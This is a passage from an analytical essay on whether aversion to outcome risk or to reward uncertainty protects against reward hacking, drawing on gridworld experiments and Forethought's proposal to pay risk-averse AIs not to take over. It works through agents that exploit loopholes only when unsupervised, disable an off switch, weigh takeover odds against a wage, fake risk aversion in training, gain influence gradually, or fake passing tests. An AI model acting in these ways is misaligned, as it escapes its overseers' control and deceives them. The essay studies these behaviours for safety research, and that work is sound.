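| Method | What it optimises | Trash collected | Steps in grey border | Steps in uncertain region | Steps at target |
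|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Similarity to the expert | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 |
| RAIL | Similarity, plus CVaR across runs | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Bayesian REX | Mean reward | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| PG-BROIL | Mean, plus CVaR across rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

PG-BROIL did best on every measure. Javed and colleagues say it outperformed RAIL because RAIL protects only against random variation in outcomes under a single reward function, while PG-BROIL protects against uncertainty about the reward. We want to test that distinction, but the two methods differ in too many other ways for the result to confirm this explanation.

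PG-BROIL and RAIL differed most in their data. On TrashBot, PG-BROIL learned from three pairs of demonstrations, with the better one in each pair labelled, and had ready-made features for trash, grey squares and white squares. RAIL had only the better demonstration from each pair. Javed and colleagues chose this to make the comparison fairer, since an imitator shouldn't copy bad examples. But one of the demonstrations circles the trash without picking any up, and they blame it for the failures of the simplest imitation method they tried. RAIL may have collected little trash for the same reason.

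TrashBot also has little outcome risk for RAIL to avoid. The robot's movements are deterministic, so the main source of chance is where new trash appears after each pickup. PG-BROIL's figures come from the best of several settings, which puts a weight of 0.8 on the mean and 0.2 on the worst 5% of candidates.

PG-BROIL may avoid the grey border less reliably than the table suggests. In another comparison in the paper's appendix, it spent an average of 2.04 steps there, close to RAIL's 2.2. GAIL reduced its average to 0.35 with 82 times as much training. PG-BROIL's lead in collecting trash is more robust. It collected 9.2 pieces in the appendix run, while GAIL collected only 3.3 even with the extra training.

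RAIL also combines outcome risk aversion with a search for an unfavourable reward function. In GAIL, which RAIL builds on, the discriminator keeps changing its costs to make the agent look as bad as possible compared with the expert. Both Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues therefore class GAIL among the methods that plan for a worst-case reward function. RAIL keeps this discriminator and adds CVaR, so the "single reward function" in Javed and colleagues' explanation already comes from a search for an unfavourable one.

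On Reacher, RAIL avoided the uncertain region almost as well as PG-BROIL, spending 2.1 steps there compared with 1.7. This is weak evidence that aversion to outcome risk gives an agent a reason to avoid the region, because RAIL also spent only 4.6 of its 200 steps at the target, while PG-BROIL spent 102. An arm that rarely reaches the target is less likely to pass through the region in front of it. GAIL, which has no CVaR penalty, spent 2.3 steps in the region and 5.1 at the target, so the penalty made almost no difference to either number.

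The comparison with Bayesian REX is more informative, since both methods use a posterior from the same kind of inference. On Reacher, the posterior gave a high probability that the target was good, but the weight of the uncertain region ranged from −1 to +1, with a positive mean. Bayesian REX spent 13.5 steps in the region on average. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target than Bayesian REX did. This is good evidence that aversion to reward uncertainty keeps an agent out of a region that the demonstrations never covered. The evidence would be stronger with more than three random seeds, because the number of steps varied widely between runs.

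The same comparison on TrashBot involves a loophole instead of an unanticipated state. Time in the white area was correlated with good behaviour in the demonstrations, so the mean reward gave white squares about as much weight as trash. Bayesian REX could therefore earn points by staying on white and would gain little by collecting trash. Some candidate rewards in the posterior gave white a negative weight, so staying there scored badly under them, and PG-BROIL collected trash.

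Javed and colleagues found a similar pattern in the computer game Boxing. The mean reward gave a high weight to landing punches and little weight to being hit. PG-BROIL finished 23.9 points ahead of its opponent on average, and none of the five alternatives did better than 1.7. This supports the claim that an agent that represents its uncertainty about the reward, and is averse to that uncertainty, can avoid exploiting a loophole. It doesn't show how an agent averse to outcome risk would perform with the same rewards.

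### Simulated annotators

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a 93.6% reduction in reward hacking on a gridworld, but the experiment makes the problem too easy. The agent lowers an action's score when its five estimates of the action's value disagree, or when three annotators disagree about the reward. The experiment simulates each annotator by adding random noise to the true reward. For one annotator, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 elsewhere. The simulation therefore marks the traps in advance, which nobody could do for an unanticipated state.

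Without the annotators, the agent still visited the trap on the smallest grid only 4 times, compared with 16.2 for ordinary Q-learning. But all five value estimates are trained on the same proxy reward, so they differ in how much proxy reward they predict an action will bring, and these differences tend to shrink as the agent gains experience.

It is also unclear whether the full method solved the task. Its true return was −4.0, which is what an agent gets if it takes all 40 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 each, and never reaches the goal or a trap. But its reported proxy return of 9.1 would mean it reached the goal. None of the nine baseline algorithms applies a risk measure to the return, so the study doesn't test outcome risk aversion either.

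### A cleaner test

As of late 2026, no published experiment seems to compare two agents with the same rewards, data and training, one averse to outcome risk and the other to reward uncertainty. Rigter and colleagues point out that earlier work on uncertain environments usually averages over chance within each possible environment, which removes outcome risk. Their own agent is averse to both outcome risk and uncertainty, but the uncertainty is about how the environment works rather than the reward. The driving task described earlier compares more similar agents, but they too are uncertain about the environment, specifically the probability of a crash.

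PG-BROIL already produces almost everything a clean test would need. At each stage of training it samples some runs and scores every run under every candidate reward function. We can picture the scores as a table with a row for each run and a column for each candidate. Let r_i(τ) be the return of run τ under candidate i. PG-BROIL averages each column and then applies CVaR to the averages:

CVaR over i of [mean over τ of r_i(τ)].

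To get an agent that is averse only to outcome risk, we would average each row and then apply CVaR to those averages:

CVaR over τ of [mean over i of r_i(τ)].

Both agents could use the same network, candidates, α and amount of training. On the three-route grid with α at 10%, the first agent takes the ice and the second crosses the red tile, although both start from the same numbers. A literal agent's table has only one column, so only CVaR across runs can affect that agent.

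The environment would need a risk that the proxy describes correctly, like the ice, as well as terrain that the designer never considered. Javed and colleagues' simplest navigation task comes close. A robot whose movements include some random noise heads for a goal, and a grey region on the way has an uncertain value. The candidate values range from −500, with a probability of 5%, to +50, and their mean is +5. As the mean got less weight, the robots went from driving straight through the region to avoiding it almost entirely. But these robots differed only in their aversion to reward uncertainty, and the noise doesn't make any route especially dangerous. Adding a patch of ice and a robot averse to outcome risk would make this a reasonable test.

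The researchers would have to check that each kind of aversion works. If they blocked the way through the grey region, the outcome-averse robot should avoid the ice. If it didn't, its failure to avoid the grey region might only mean that training had gone wrong. They should also try a range of values for α and report them all, because the worst 10% of runs and the worst 10% of candidates don't represent the same amount of caution.

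Giving the agents a posterior directly would be better than having them infer one from demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues, like many others, assume that the demonstrator cares only about expected return. If a real demonstrator takes the long way round the ice because she dislikes the risk of a delay, an agent that makes this assumption might conclude that ice is bad in itself. Its estimate of the reward would then include her dislike of risk.

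Both agents should face terrain that is sometimes harmful, sometimes harmless and sometimes good, and the researchers should score them on the true return. Counting contacts with the terrain, as in Lavaland, would favor an agent that avoids everything new. The true return would also show how much useful reward each agent gives up.

We know from the proof what a perfect planner would do when every route has a certain return, and we can calculate what it would do in cases like the three-route grid. The open question is how agents behave when they learn by trial and error. An outcome-averse agent trained with CVaR learns mainly from its worst runs, so it might explore differently and take longer to find a loophole, or miss it altogether. If so, it would be safer in practice than the argument suggests, at least until someone trained it for longer or showed it the loophole.

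## When aversion to risky outcomes helps, and when it makes matters worse

Aversion to outcome risk does not guarantee protection when the reward is wrong, but it may keep the agent away from behaviour the designer wants to prevent if that behaviour sometimes earns a low return by the agent's own measure. It can also do harm, because the main risk to the agent's return is sometimes a safeguard that the designer built.

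### The right reward in a changed world

The suite of grids that includes the boat race also has a "lava world", where the agent crosses a bridge over a lake of lava. Reaching the goal is worth 50 points and each step costs 1. According to DeepMind's *Specifying AI safety problems*, a post that accompanied the suite, stepping on the lava brings a negative reward and ends the episode. The designers anticipated the lava and specified its reward correctly, but the agent trains on one map and is tested on another, where the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The shortest route on the training map runs beside the lava, so an agent that repeats it on the new map may walk into the lava.

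Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent can either check for lava as it goes and steer around it, or follow a fixed route that stays as far from the lava as the training map allows. They call the fixed route risk-sensitive. A margin of one cell is enough if the lava moves by one cell, and a similar margin protected the CVaR planner when its obstacles moved.

An agent that maximises CVaR would not necessarily choose the wider route, though, because moves on the training map have deterministic results. The designers would have to make its moves slightly unreliable during training. Suppose the short route returns 42 and the wide one 38. With reliable moves, a risk-neutral agent and a CVaR maximiser both take the short route. Now suppose that noise tips the agent into the lava on 3% of short runs, for a return of −55, and does no harm on the wide route. The short route's mean is 0.97 × 42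 + 0.03 × (−55) = 39.1, which is still above 38, so the risk-neutral agent still takes it. Its CVaR at 10% is only (0.03 × (−55) + 0.07 × 42) / 0.10 = 12.9, so the CVaR maximiser takes the wide route. That choice also prepares it for a shift in the lava that was not part of its training.

Leike and colleagues did not train an agent like this. On the altered maps, Rainbow had an average return of −72.5 and A2C of −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. Both algorithms ignore risk, so we can't tell from these results how much caution would have helped.

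In Lavaland, by contrast, the proxy reward is wrong about lava, so adding noise to the robot's moves would not teach it to keep away from the lava. Leike and colleagues call lava world a robustness problem because the agent sees the reward its designers want it to maximise, and the boat race a specification problem because the agent sees a different one. An agent has an incentive to solve robustness problems by itself, since becoming more robust usually earns it more reward, but it has no such incentive to correct a faulty reward function.

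### Loopholes that can fail

On the three-route grid, the literal agent crossed the red tile because it was averse to slips, and that loophole never failed. Other loopholes are risky. Suppose the intended route returns 12 on every run. The agent can instead try to trick a sensor, which gives the designer nothing useful but returns 40 if the trick works and 0 if it fails.

Let f be the probability that the trick fails. A risk-neutral agent tries it if 40 × (1 − f) is more than 12, which means at any failure rate below 70%. For an agent that maximises CVaR at 10%, a failure rate of 10% or more fills the whole worst tenth of runs with failures, and the trick scores 0. Below 10%, the worst tenth contains all the failures and some successes:

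CVaR = (f × 0 + (0.10 − f) × 40) / 0.10 = 40 − 400f.

This is more than 12 only if f is below 0.07, so the cautious agent refuses the trick until its failure rate drops below 7%.

| Failure rate | Mean return of the trick | CVaR, worst 10% | Neutral agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 0 | Intended route | Intended route |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | Trick | Intended route |
| 8% | 36.8 | 8 | Trick | Intended route |
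| 5% | 38 | 20 | Trick | Trick |
| 1% | 39.6 | 36 | Trick | Trick |

For any α, the threshold failure rate is 0.7 × α. To start using the trick, the agent that looks at the worst 10% of outcomes needs a failure rate one-tenth of the neutral agent's threshold, and one that looks at the worst 1% needs a rate one-hundredth of it. If practice halves the failure rate every month, these agents start using the trick about three and seven months after the neutral agent. The delay may give the designer time to find the loophole, but risk aversion doesn't remove it. An agent with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1 starts using the trick sooner than these two, at a failure rate of about 16%.

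Raising the trick's return from 40 to 4,000 would raise the threshold only from 7% to just under 10%, so the agent would accept the trick only slightly sooner. But the agent can also reduce the risk without becoming more skilful. If each attempt independently fails 20% of the time and the agent can try twice without added penalty, both attempts fail only 4% of the time and the trick becomes acceptable.

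So the protection fades as the agent becomes more competent and better at finding loopholes.

Designers can instead keep the loophole risky, but the risk disappears if the agent can tell when it will be penalized. In another of DeepMind's grids, "absent supervisor", the short route to the goal crosses a yellow tile. An agent that steps on it loses 30 points if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of the episodes, and nothing otherwise. The true reward deducts the 30 points either way. Because the agent can see whether the supervisor is there, it faces no gamble. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent, and a CVaR agent would have the same reason to do so.

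Leike and colleagues suggest randomised inspections as a possible remedy. Suppose the shortcut saves 4 points and an inspector checks a share p of runs, without the agent knowing which. A risk-neutral agent stays off the tile if the expected penalty, 30 × p, is more than 4, so the inspector must check more than 13% of runs. An agent that maximises CVaR at 10% gives each inspection ten times as much weight, so checking slightly more than 1.3% of runs is enough. Outcome risk aversion would help here by reducing the number of inspections needed by a factor of ten. But the inspector still has to recognise the loophole, so this doesn't help with lava that nobody thought to penalise.

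### Takeover as a gamble

A similar calculation underlies a proposal for more powerful systems. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends that AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that each extra dollar would be worth less to the AI than the last. The aim is to limit the damage if training also gives an AI goals its developers did not intend, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

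A paperclip-maker like this may have nothing to lose by rebelling, because its developers would shut it down if they discovered its goal. They could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate. But if the AI is risk-neutral in resources and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe. A risk-averse AI would settle for much less. Forethought's example has the utility function

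u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments. Having nothing is worth 0, $100 is worth 0.63, $400 is worth 0.98, and no amount is worth more than 1.

Suppose that a successful takeover brings vast resources, with a utility of about 1, and a failed one leaves the AI with nothing. At a 50% chance of success, rebelling has an expected utility of 0.5. The developers offer x dollars for cooperation, but the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that they will pay. It cooperates if

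0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which requires x > 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought gives the figure as about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

More generally, if the AI gives probability q to being paid and p to a successful takeover, the necessary offer is

x = 100 × ln(q / (q − p)).

The size of the universe does not appear in this formula, because extra resources are worth almost nothing to the AI after the first few hundred dollars. For the same reason, raising the prize to 4,000 barely tempted the agent with the sensor trick. Only the probabilities matter, and some offer will work as long as the AI is more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover.

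Forethought's utility function ranks gambles in the same order as Howard and Matheson's exponential criterion, with wealth in place of return. It has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the AI's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't depend on how much it owns. If the AI rejects one gamble, it also rejects a long series of independent gambles of the same kind, so it won't take risks on the grounds that they will average out.

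The wage can also work if the AI is much less risk-averse than intended. An AI with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01 is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, but about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation at the same odds. Forethought notes that this is roughly $1,000 a day, which could be a good price for the work of a superintelligent system.

### Where the offer stops working

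Forethought says the method fails against an AI that is almost certain to succeed. If the AI is 99% sure of being paid and gives a takeover a 90% chance of success, $240 is enough to make it prefer payment. At a 98% chance it takes about $460, and at 99.5% no sum works. Forethought hopes that weaker systems will come first. They would have reason to doubt their chances, since any apparent opportunity could be a test, and developers could pay them to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe.

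Too much risk aversion also causes trouble. Suppose the AI can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.01, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.50 and theft 0.09. With a coefficient of 0.1, cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 and theft 0.63, so the AI steals. Its preference switches at a coefficient of about 0.07.

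Even the original AI would prefer to steal if it could take more. At a 99% chance of success, stealing anything above about $70 has a higher expected utility than a 51% chance of $394. Making the developers' promise more believable would help, because if the AI were also 99% sure of its wage, it would steal only if the theft brought in more than the wage. But the AI's caution favours whichever option is more likely to bring in a modest amount, even if that option is theft.

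The proposal is therefore consistent with the argument about misspecified rewards. A failed takeover is bad for the AI by its own measure, and worse because it also loses its wage, so the AI can be deterred without caring what a takeover would do to people. Once a takeover becomes reliable, its utility for the AI is close to 1, and the AI still gives no weight to the harm to everyone else. Forethought also accepts that, at least in principle, an AI can be risk-averse in resources and still cheat on tasks. For example, a coding system that can reliably fake a passing test takes no gamble by doing so.

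Current models are far less cautious than Forethought's example AI, which would swap a 50% chance of $20 million for a certain $70. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much expected value models would give up to avoid a gamble. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and roughly 15% at $10 million, while GPT 5.6 Sol went from nothing to about 8%. Because the models' risk aversion changed with the stakes, tests with small sums may not predict behaviour with large ones.

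Developers can't safely test an AI by offering it a real chance of world domination, so Forethought suggests training on gambles below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports early experiments in which caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. An AI that already wants vast resources could also fake risk aversion during training and drop it later. Forethought thinks this is less likely than with other training targets because risk aversion is simple and quick to learn, but acknowledges that it could still happen.

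### Objections to buying cooperation

A reader of the Forethought newsletter asked whether the scheme would remove "warning shots", the failed attempts that might alert people to the danger, since a cautious AI would rebel only when nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI paid to prove it was misaligned would provide a similar warning without the damage. A foiled takeover would probably persuade more people, because people could dismiss a paid confession in a laboratory as a model responding to a strange incentive. The confession still seems better on balance. An AI that wants to succeed won't rebel if it has no chance, so waiting for a foiled attempt means risking a successful one.

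A harder objection is that people can't easily check some work, especially research on aligning more powerful systems. If the AI is paid for research that merely looks good, producing such research is a reliable loophole in the payment scheme. Forethought suggests audits, debate between AI systems, and delaying payment until people can judge the work properly. A five-year delay would raise the $394 to about $633. Random audits should work better on a cautious AI than on a risk-neutral one, as they did with the yellow tile, but only if the auditors can tell good research from bad.

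Thornley also considers a case where a catastrophe is likely whatever the AI does. Honest advice leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe, while rebelling leaves a 50% chance of the worst outcome, a catastrophe in which the AI has saved nothing. The cautious AI may still prefer to give honest advice if it can first "bank" some gains that the catastrophe can't undo. If b is its chance of doing so, honest advice leaves a 99% × (1 − b) chance of the worst outcome, which is below 50% if b is above 49.5%. Thornley thinks most goals allow banking. An AI that wants to have created many paperclips can make some now, and one that wants paperclips to exist in the year 3000 can try launching them into space. This may be true, but the scheme exists because developers may not know what the AI wants, and an AI whose progress is easy to undo would have less reason to cooperate.

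Cooperation may also be less safe for the AI than it looks, for instance if the AI expects a rival system to seize control soon. It might put its chance of collecting and using its wage at 40% and its own chance of succeeding at a takeover at 45%. The formula then has no solution, so no offer would persuade the AI to cooperate, even though its takeover would probably fail. Developers can make their own promises more credible, but they may not be able to rule out a rival.

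A takeover also doesn't have to involve one risky moment. An AI could gradually gain influence by doing its work well, shaping decisions, and becoming hard to replace. If each step looked acceptable, it might never have to risk its wage on an uncertain rebellion. A risk-averse AI would prefer this route to an open revolt for the same reason the robot preferred the red tile to the ice.

### Disabling the off switch

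In the examples so far, the agent avoided failures that the designer also wanted to prevent. An agent can also treat human control as a risk to avoid. Leike and colleagues' "off-switch" grid represents a warehouse robot that must pass through a narrow corridor to reach its goal. People often need to stop it there to prevent collisions with other workers. When the robot enters a certain cell in the corridor, there is a 50% chance that it will be interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. The robot can prevent this by making a detour to press a button that disables the interruption.

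The goal is worth 50 points, each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. An interrupted robot therefore has a return of −100. Suppose the direct path takes n moves. Without pressing the button, the robot's mean return is

0.5 × (50 − n) + 0.5 × (−100) = −25 − n/2.

If the detour adds d moves, pressing the button gives a certain return of 50 − n − d. A neutral robot is willing to press it as long as 50 − n − d is at least −25 − n/2, so it accepts a detour of up to (150 − n)/2 moves.

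A robot that judges the direct path by the worst half of its runs counts only the interrupted ones, so the path scores −100. Pressing the button scores 50 − n − d, which is at least as good for detours of up to 150 − n moves, twice as many as the neutral robot accepts. The 100-step limit cuts this to 100 − n, since a longer path would never reach the goal. With a direct path of 10 moves, the neutral robot accepts a detour of up to 70 extra moves and the cautious robot up to 90, so the cautious robot will go to the button whenever it can still reach the goal in time.

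The difference is larger when interruptions are rare. If their probability is p, the neutral robot accepts up to p × (150 − n) extra moves. With CVaR at level α, the limit is p × (150 − n)/α as long as p is no higher than α, and 150 − n above that. For a direct path of 10 moves:

| Chance of interruption | Longest detour, neutral | Longest detour, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 | 90 (step limit) |
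| 20% | 28 | 90 (step limit) |
| 5% | 7 | 70 |
| 1% | 1 | 14 |

Suppose people interrupt the robot on only 5% of runs and the designers put the button 20 moves out of the way. The neutral robot would leave the button alone, but the cautious one would go and press it, because the same factor of ten that made rare inspections effective also makes rare interruptions worth preventing.

The designers want the robot neither to seek nor to avoid interruptions. Their true reward equals the visible reward on uninterrupted episodes, so the time the robot spends going to the button only loses them reward. The robot's reward does not include the other workers. In the experiments, A2C learned to press the button without any risk aversion, because the detour on the actual grid is short. Rainbow's indifference to interruptions came from its learning rule rather than its attitude to risk, because it learned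 from the action that the interruption forced on it instead of the one it had proposed.

Leike and colleagues note that an agent may also have an incentive to turn itself off, if doing so is worth more than continuing. Outcome risk aversion can also encourage this. Suppose switching off returns 0, while the task returns 40 on 90% of runs and −50 on the rest. The task's mean return is 31, but its CVaR at 10% is −50, so an agent that maximizes CVaR switches itself off. That is safer than disabling the switch, but the designer loses a useful robot.

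One proposed repair continues the interrupted episode in simulation and gives the robot the reward it would have earned by carrying on. An interrupted run then returns 50 − n, just like an uninterrupted one. Interruptions therefore cause no spread in the return, and neither the neutral nor the cautious robot would make even one extra move to prevent them. The repair changes the proxy reward so that human control no longer affects the return as an accident would. Adjusting α would only change how many extra moves the robot would make to avoid being interrupted.

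### Paying any price for certainty

The off-switch robot can take only a limited number of steps. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes what can happen without such a limit. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of one of the book's chapters, gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping.

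Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that they exist. If the agent is 99.9% sure they exist and another inspection would make it 99.99% sure, inspecting adds 0.0009 to its expected utility and stopping adds nothing. The agent places no value on the resources an inspection uses, so it would build any number of cameras, laboratories and backup factories for the next small gain. It would do this without any special aversion to risk, because only the remaining doubt can still affect its expected utility.

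Once a strongly risk-averse agent has a modest amount of wealth, it may give up most of it to remove a small chance of losing everything. Suppose Forethought's example AI has $1,000 and faces a 1% chance of losing it all. A risk-neutral AI would pay at most $10 to remove that risk. The example AI would pay up to $540, because having $460 for certain gives it the same expected utility as keeping the $1,000 and the risk. If it had $1 million, it would give up all but about $461 to remove the same 1% risk. Even if the risk were only one in a million, it would give up all but about $1,382.

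The sums in Forethought's proposal are small, so an AI living on 10 cents a day could not buy much security. Seizing control to gain security would itself be risky, so the AI holds back. The proposal therefore relies on that risk, not on the AI having all it needs. If the AI could disable human oversight with almost no chance of failure, even a small remaining danger to its wealth could be reason enough to do so.

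Forethought considers a similar worry, that a cautious AI might take over to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, and there is an independent 20% chance that 2,000 red ones will appear unless the AI successfully takes over. Rebellion has a 50% chance of success, so it would reduce the probability of the catastrophe to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the probability stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of having received its $394 and made 394 blue paperclips, which would partially compensate for the red ones. The chance of a catastrophe with no compensation is then 0.20 × 0.49 = 9.8%, slightly less than 10%, so the AI cooperates.

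This shows that a fear of catastrophe does not have to lead to rebellion, but the example depends on the payment still being useful in a disaster. If the red paperclips came with an event that destroyed everything the AI had made, the payment would not help. The AI would then rebel, because rebelling would reduce the chance of the worst outcome from 20% to 10%.

The same AI would turn down a near-certainty of unlimited blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The bad outcome has a utility of about −485 million, so even that chance lowers expected utility by 4.85, while the good outcome can raise it by at most 1. Forethought warns that an AI with this attitude to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because it slightly raised the risk of a hellish future. It might even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse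 fate. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare, and prefers systems that aim to follow instructions within constraints.

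## Where aversion to reward uncertainty fails, and other kinds of caution

Uncertainty about its reward function does not always stop an agent from driving across the lava, and an agent can have a good reason to avoid the lava without that uncertainty. Both kinds of case count against the claim that only reward uncertainty makes an agent avoid unanticipated states.

### When every candidate makes the same mistake

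In inverse reward design, every candidate reward function is a weighted sum of the robot's features. If no weighted sum comes close to the true reward, every candidate in the posterior is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect this to happen if the robot records Lavaland's terrain as RGB values (amounts of red, green and blue).

They don't work the example through, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose targets are pure yellow, grass is pure green and lava is pure red. In RGB values, yellow is red plus green, so every weighted sum obeys

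value of yellow = value of red + value of green.

The value of lava must therefore equal the value of a target minus the value of grass. With Lavaland's rewards of 1 for a target and −0.2 for grass, lava is worth 1.2, more than a target. The candidate reward functions may differ in the exact numbers, but all those that rank targets above grass give lava a positive value. Planning for the worst of them therefore doesn't help, and more evidence from lawns only makes the robot more confident that lava is valuable.

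In the experiment with 50 raw numbers per square, the robot did avoid most of the lava, probably because three familiar terrains left many of the 50 weights undetermined. But extra features have a price. If every shade of green had its own feature, a lawn after rain would count as unfamiliar terrain. (Separately trained reward models can share errors too, which matters for language models.)

### A wrong model of the designer

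Inverse reward design also assumes that designers rarely make mistakes that would lead to bad results in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this a relatively simple model of error and suggest replacing it with one that allows for systematic errors.

Forgetting is an obvious systematic error. Suppose the training yard has a flower bed, and the proxy reward is 12 for the route through it and 10 for the route around it. If the engineer cares about the flowers, the true reward deducts 8 for driving through the bed, so that route is worth 4. The robot thinks it equally likely that she cares and that she doesn't. She could include the deduction of 8 in the proxy or leave it out, and she leaves it out.

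With β = 1, an engineer who minds would make this mistake with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹⁰) = 0.25%, while one who doesn't mind would write no deduction 88% of the time. The robot therefore concludes there is a 0.3% chance that she minds. But suppose half of all engineers never think about flower beds and write no deduction regardless of their preference. The correct probability is then 35%. A robot that plans for the worst 10% of candidates would go round the flowers if it used 35%, but at 0.3% it drives through them because such an unlikely candidate barely affects the plan's score.

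Here the robot wrongly assumes that the engineer had everything in the yard in mind. A map of the yard doesn't show what she noticed.

### Refusing the pot of gold

A cautious planner avoids good novelties along with bad ones, as the pot of gold example showed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) criticise inverse reward design for this in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*.

How much a robot loses by avoiding new things depends on how often they are harmful. In the three-route grid, avoiding a harmful red tile gained 96 points and avoiding a harmless one lost 4. A robot that meets many such tiles therefore benefits from avoiding them all only if more than 4% are harmful. If crossing a harmless tile also earns 10 points, the break-even share rises to 13%. A household robot meets new rugs, toys and parcels every week, and very few of them are harmful.

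Stronger aversion can make the agent useless or even harmful. Suppose the intended task has a mean return of 20 with a standard deviation of 1 across the candidate reward functions, while a destructive action returns −50 under all of them. With a variance penalty of λ = 100, the task scores 20 − 100 = −80 and the destructive action still scores −50, so the agent prefers the destructive action. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, warns of this and of a milder failure, "blindness to success", in which the robot ignores its goal and stays where it is certain of the reward.

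### Asking the designer

Someone who knows what the new tile is worth can solve this problem by telling the robot. Liampas tested a way for the robot to ask the designer, using grids of 12 by 12 squares. The robot offers her a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that produces the best behaviour on a given map. The robot then updates its posterior, treating her choice as evidence much as inverse reward design treats a proxy reward. It selects the question it expects to be most informative.

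In active inverse reward design, an earlier method, the robot asks all its questions about one training map. Liampas's robot collects the maps it meets in use into batches, asks the same question about each map in a batch, and starts the next batch with the resulting posterior. Until it knows more, it plans cautiously, scoring each state by either the lowest reward that a sample of candidate reward functions gives it or the mean of those rewards minus a multiple of their variance.

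With a single map, the robot came close to the best possible performance after about 50 answers but never fully identified the true reward, because one map cannot reveal every weight. With batches of maps, it needed between 10 and 30 answers, counting each map separately. Batches of ten maps worked best, and one question was enough. When every batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers. Early in that experiment, the cautious planner's routes had roughly half the variance across candidate rewards of the ordinary planner's routes.

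The cautious planner also earned much less while the robot was unsure. It caught up only once the ordinary planner was also optimal, so caution was useful mainly while the robot waited for answers.

A program with access to the true reward answered all the questions. A real designer would have to judge unfamiliar reward functions by the behaviour they produce, and Liampas expects people to find this difficult. The robot's feature list also included the new features from the start, with values of zero until they appeared, so the experiment doesn't test a robot with the wrong features. Such a robot might never ask the right question, because a robot that sees lava as RGB values already rates lava as good, with no uncertainty.

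*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses human feedback without a posterior. Its method trains an agent on the proxy reward and pairs the agent's runs with runs of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. A person says which run in each pair she prefers, the method learns a correction to the proxy from her answers, and the cycle repeats. Where the proxy ranked a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the worse run's reward rather than raise the better run's, because reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too high. In our example, the robot would drive over the lava in a simulator, the engineer would rank that run as worse, and the correction would lower the reward for driving over lava.

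The researchers tried this on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic lockdowns, dosing insulin, controlling traffic and watering tomatoes on a grid. After the first round of questions, no rival method did better on any of them, and the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy on all four. But on the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that some loopholes remained. A program that used the true reward again answered the questions, whereas a doctor comparing two insulin runs of 5,760 steps each could easily miss the harm.

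### Staying close to a trusted policy

Other methods keep a single reward function and restrain the agent in some other way. One is to penalise it for departing from a policy that people already trust. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, describe a recent version called occupancy-regularized policy optimization, or ORPO. It scores a policy π by

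E[proxy return] − λ × √χ²(π, trusted policy).

The chi-squared divergence χ² compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. It is large when π often does something that the trusted policy rarely does.

We can work this out for the lava field by treating the route as a single decision. Suppose the trusted policy crosses the lava on a share p of runs and the robot on a share x. The penalty is λ × |x − p| / √(p(1 − p)), while each crossing earns 6 points more than the detour. The robot crosses on every run if λ is below 6 × √(p(1 − p)) and copies the trusted policy exactly if λ is above that. If the trusted policy crosses half the time, λ must be above 3 for the robot to copy it. If it crosses on 1% of runs, a λ of 0.6 is enough, and if it never crosses, any λ above zero keeps the robot off the lava.

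This rule keeps an agent off an unfamiliar tile even though the agent has no uncertainty about its reward. It relies instead on the trusted policy behaving acceptably and so rarely entering harmful states. The rule would also keep the robot away from gold for the same reason.

The choice of penalty matters when p is small but not zero. Many methods use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. With p = 1% and λ = 1, the robot crosses on 1% of runs under the chi-squared penalty and on 80% under a KL penalty of the same weight.

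### Quantilizers

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor in 2016, limits how hard the agent optimises. It ranks actions from a trusted distribution by expected proxy return and picks at random from the top share q. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a formal definition, including how to split probability among actions tied at the threshold.

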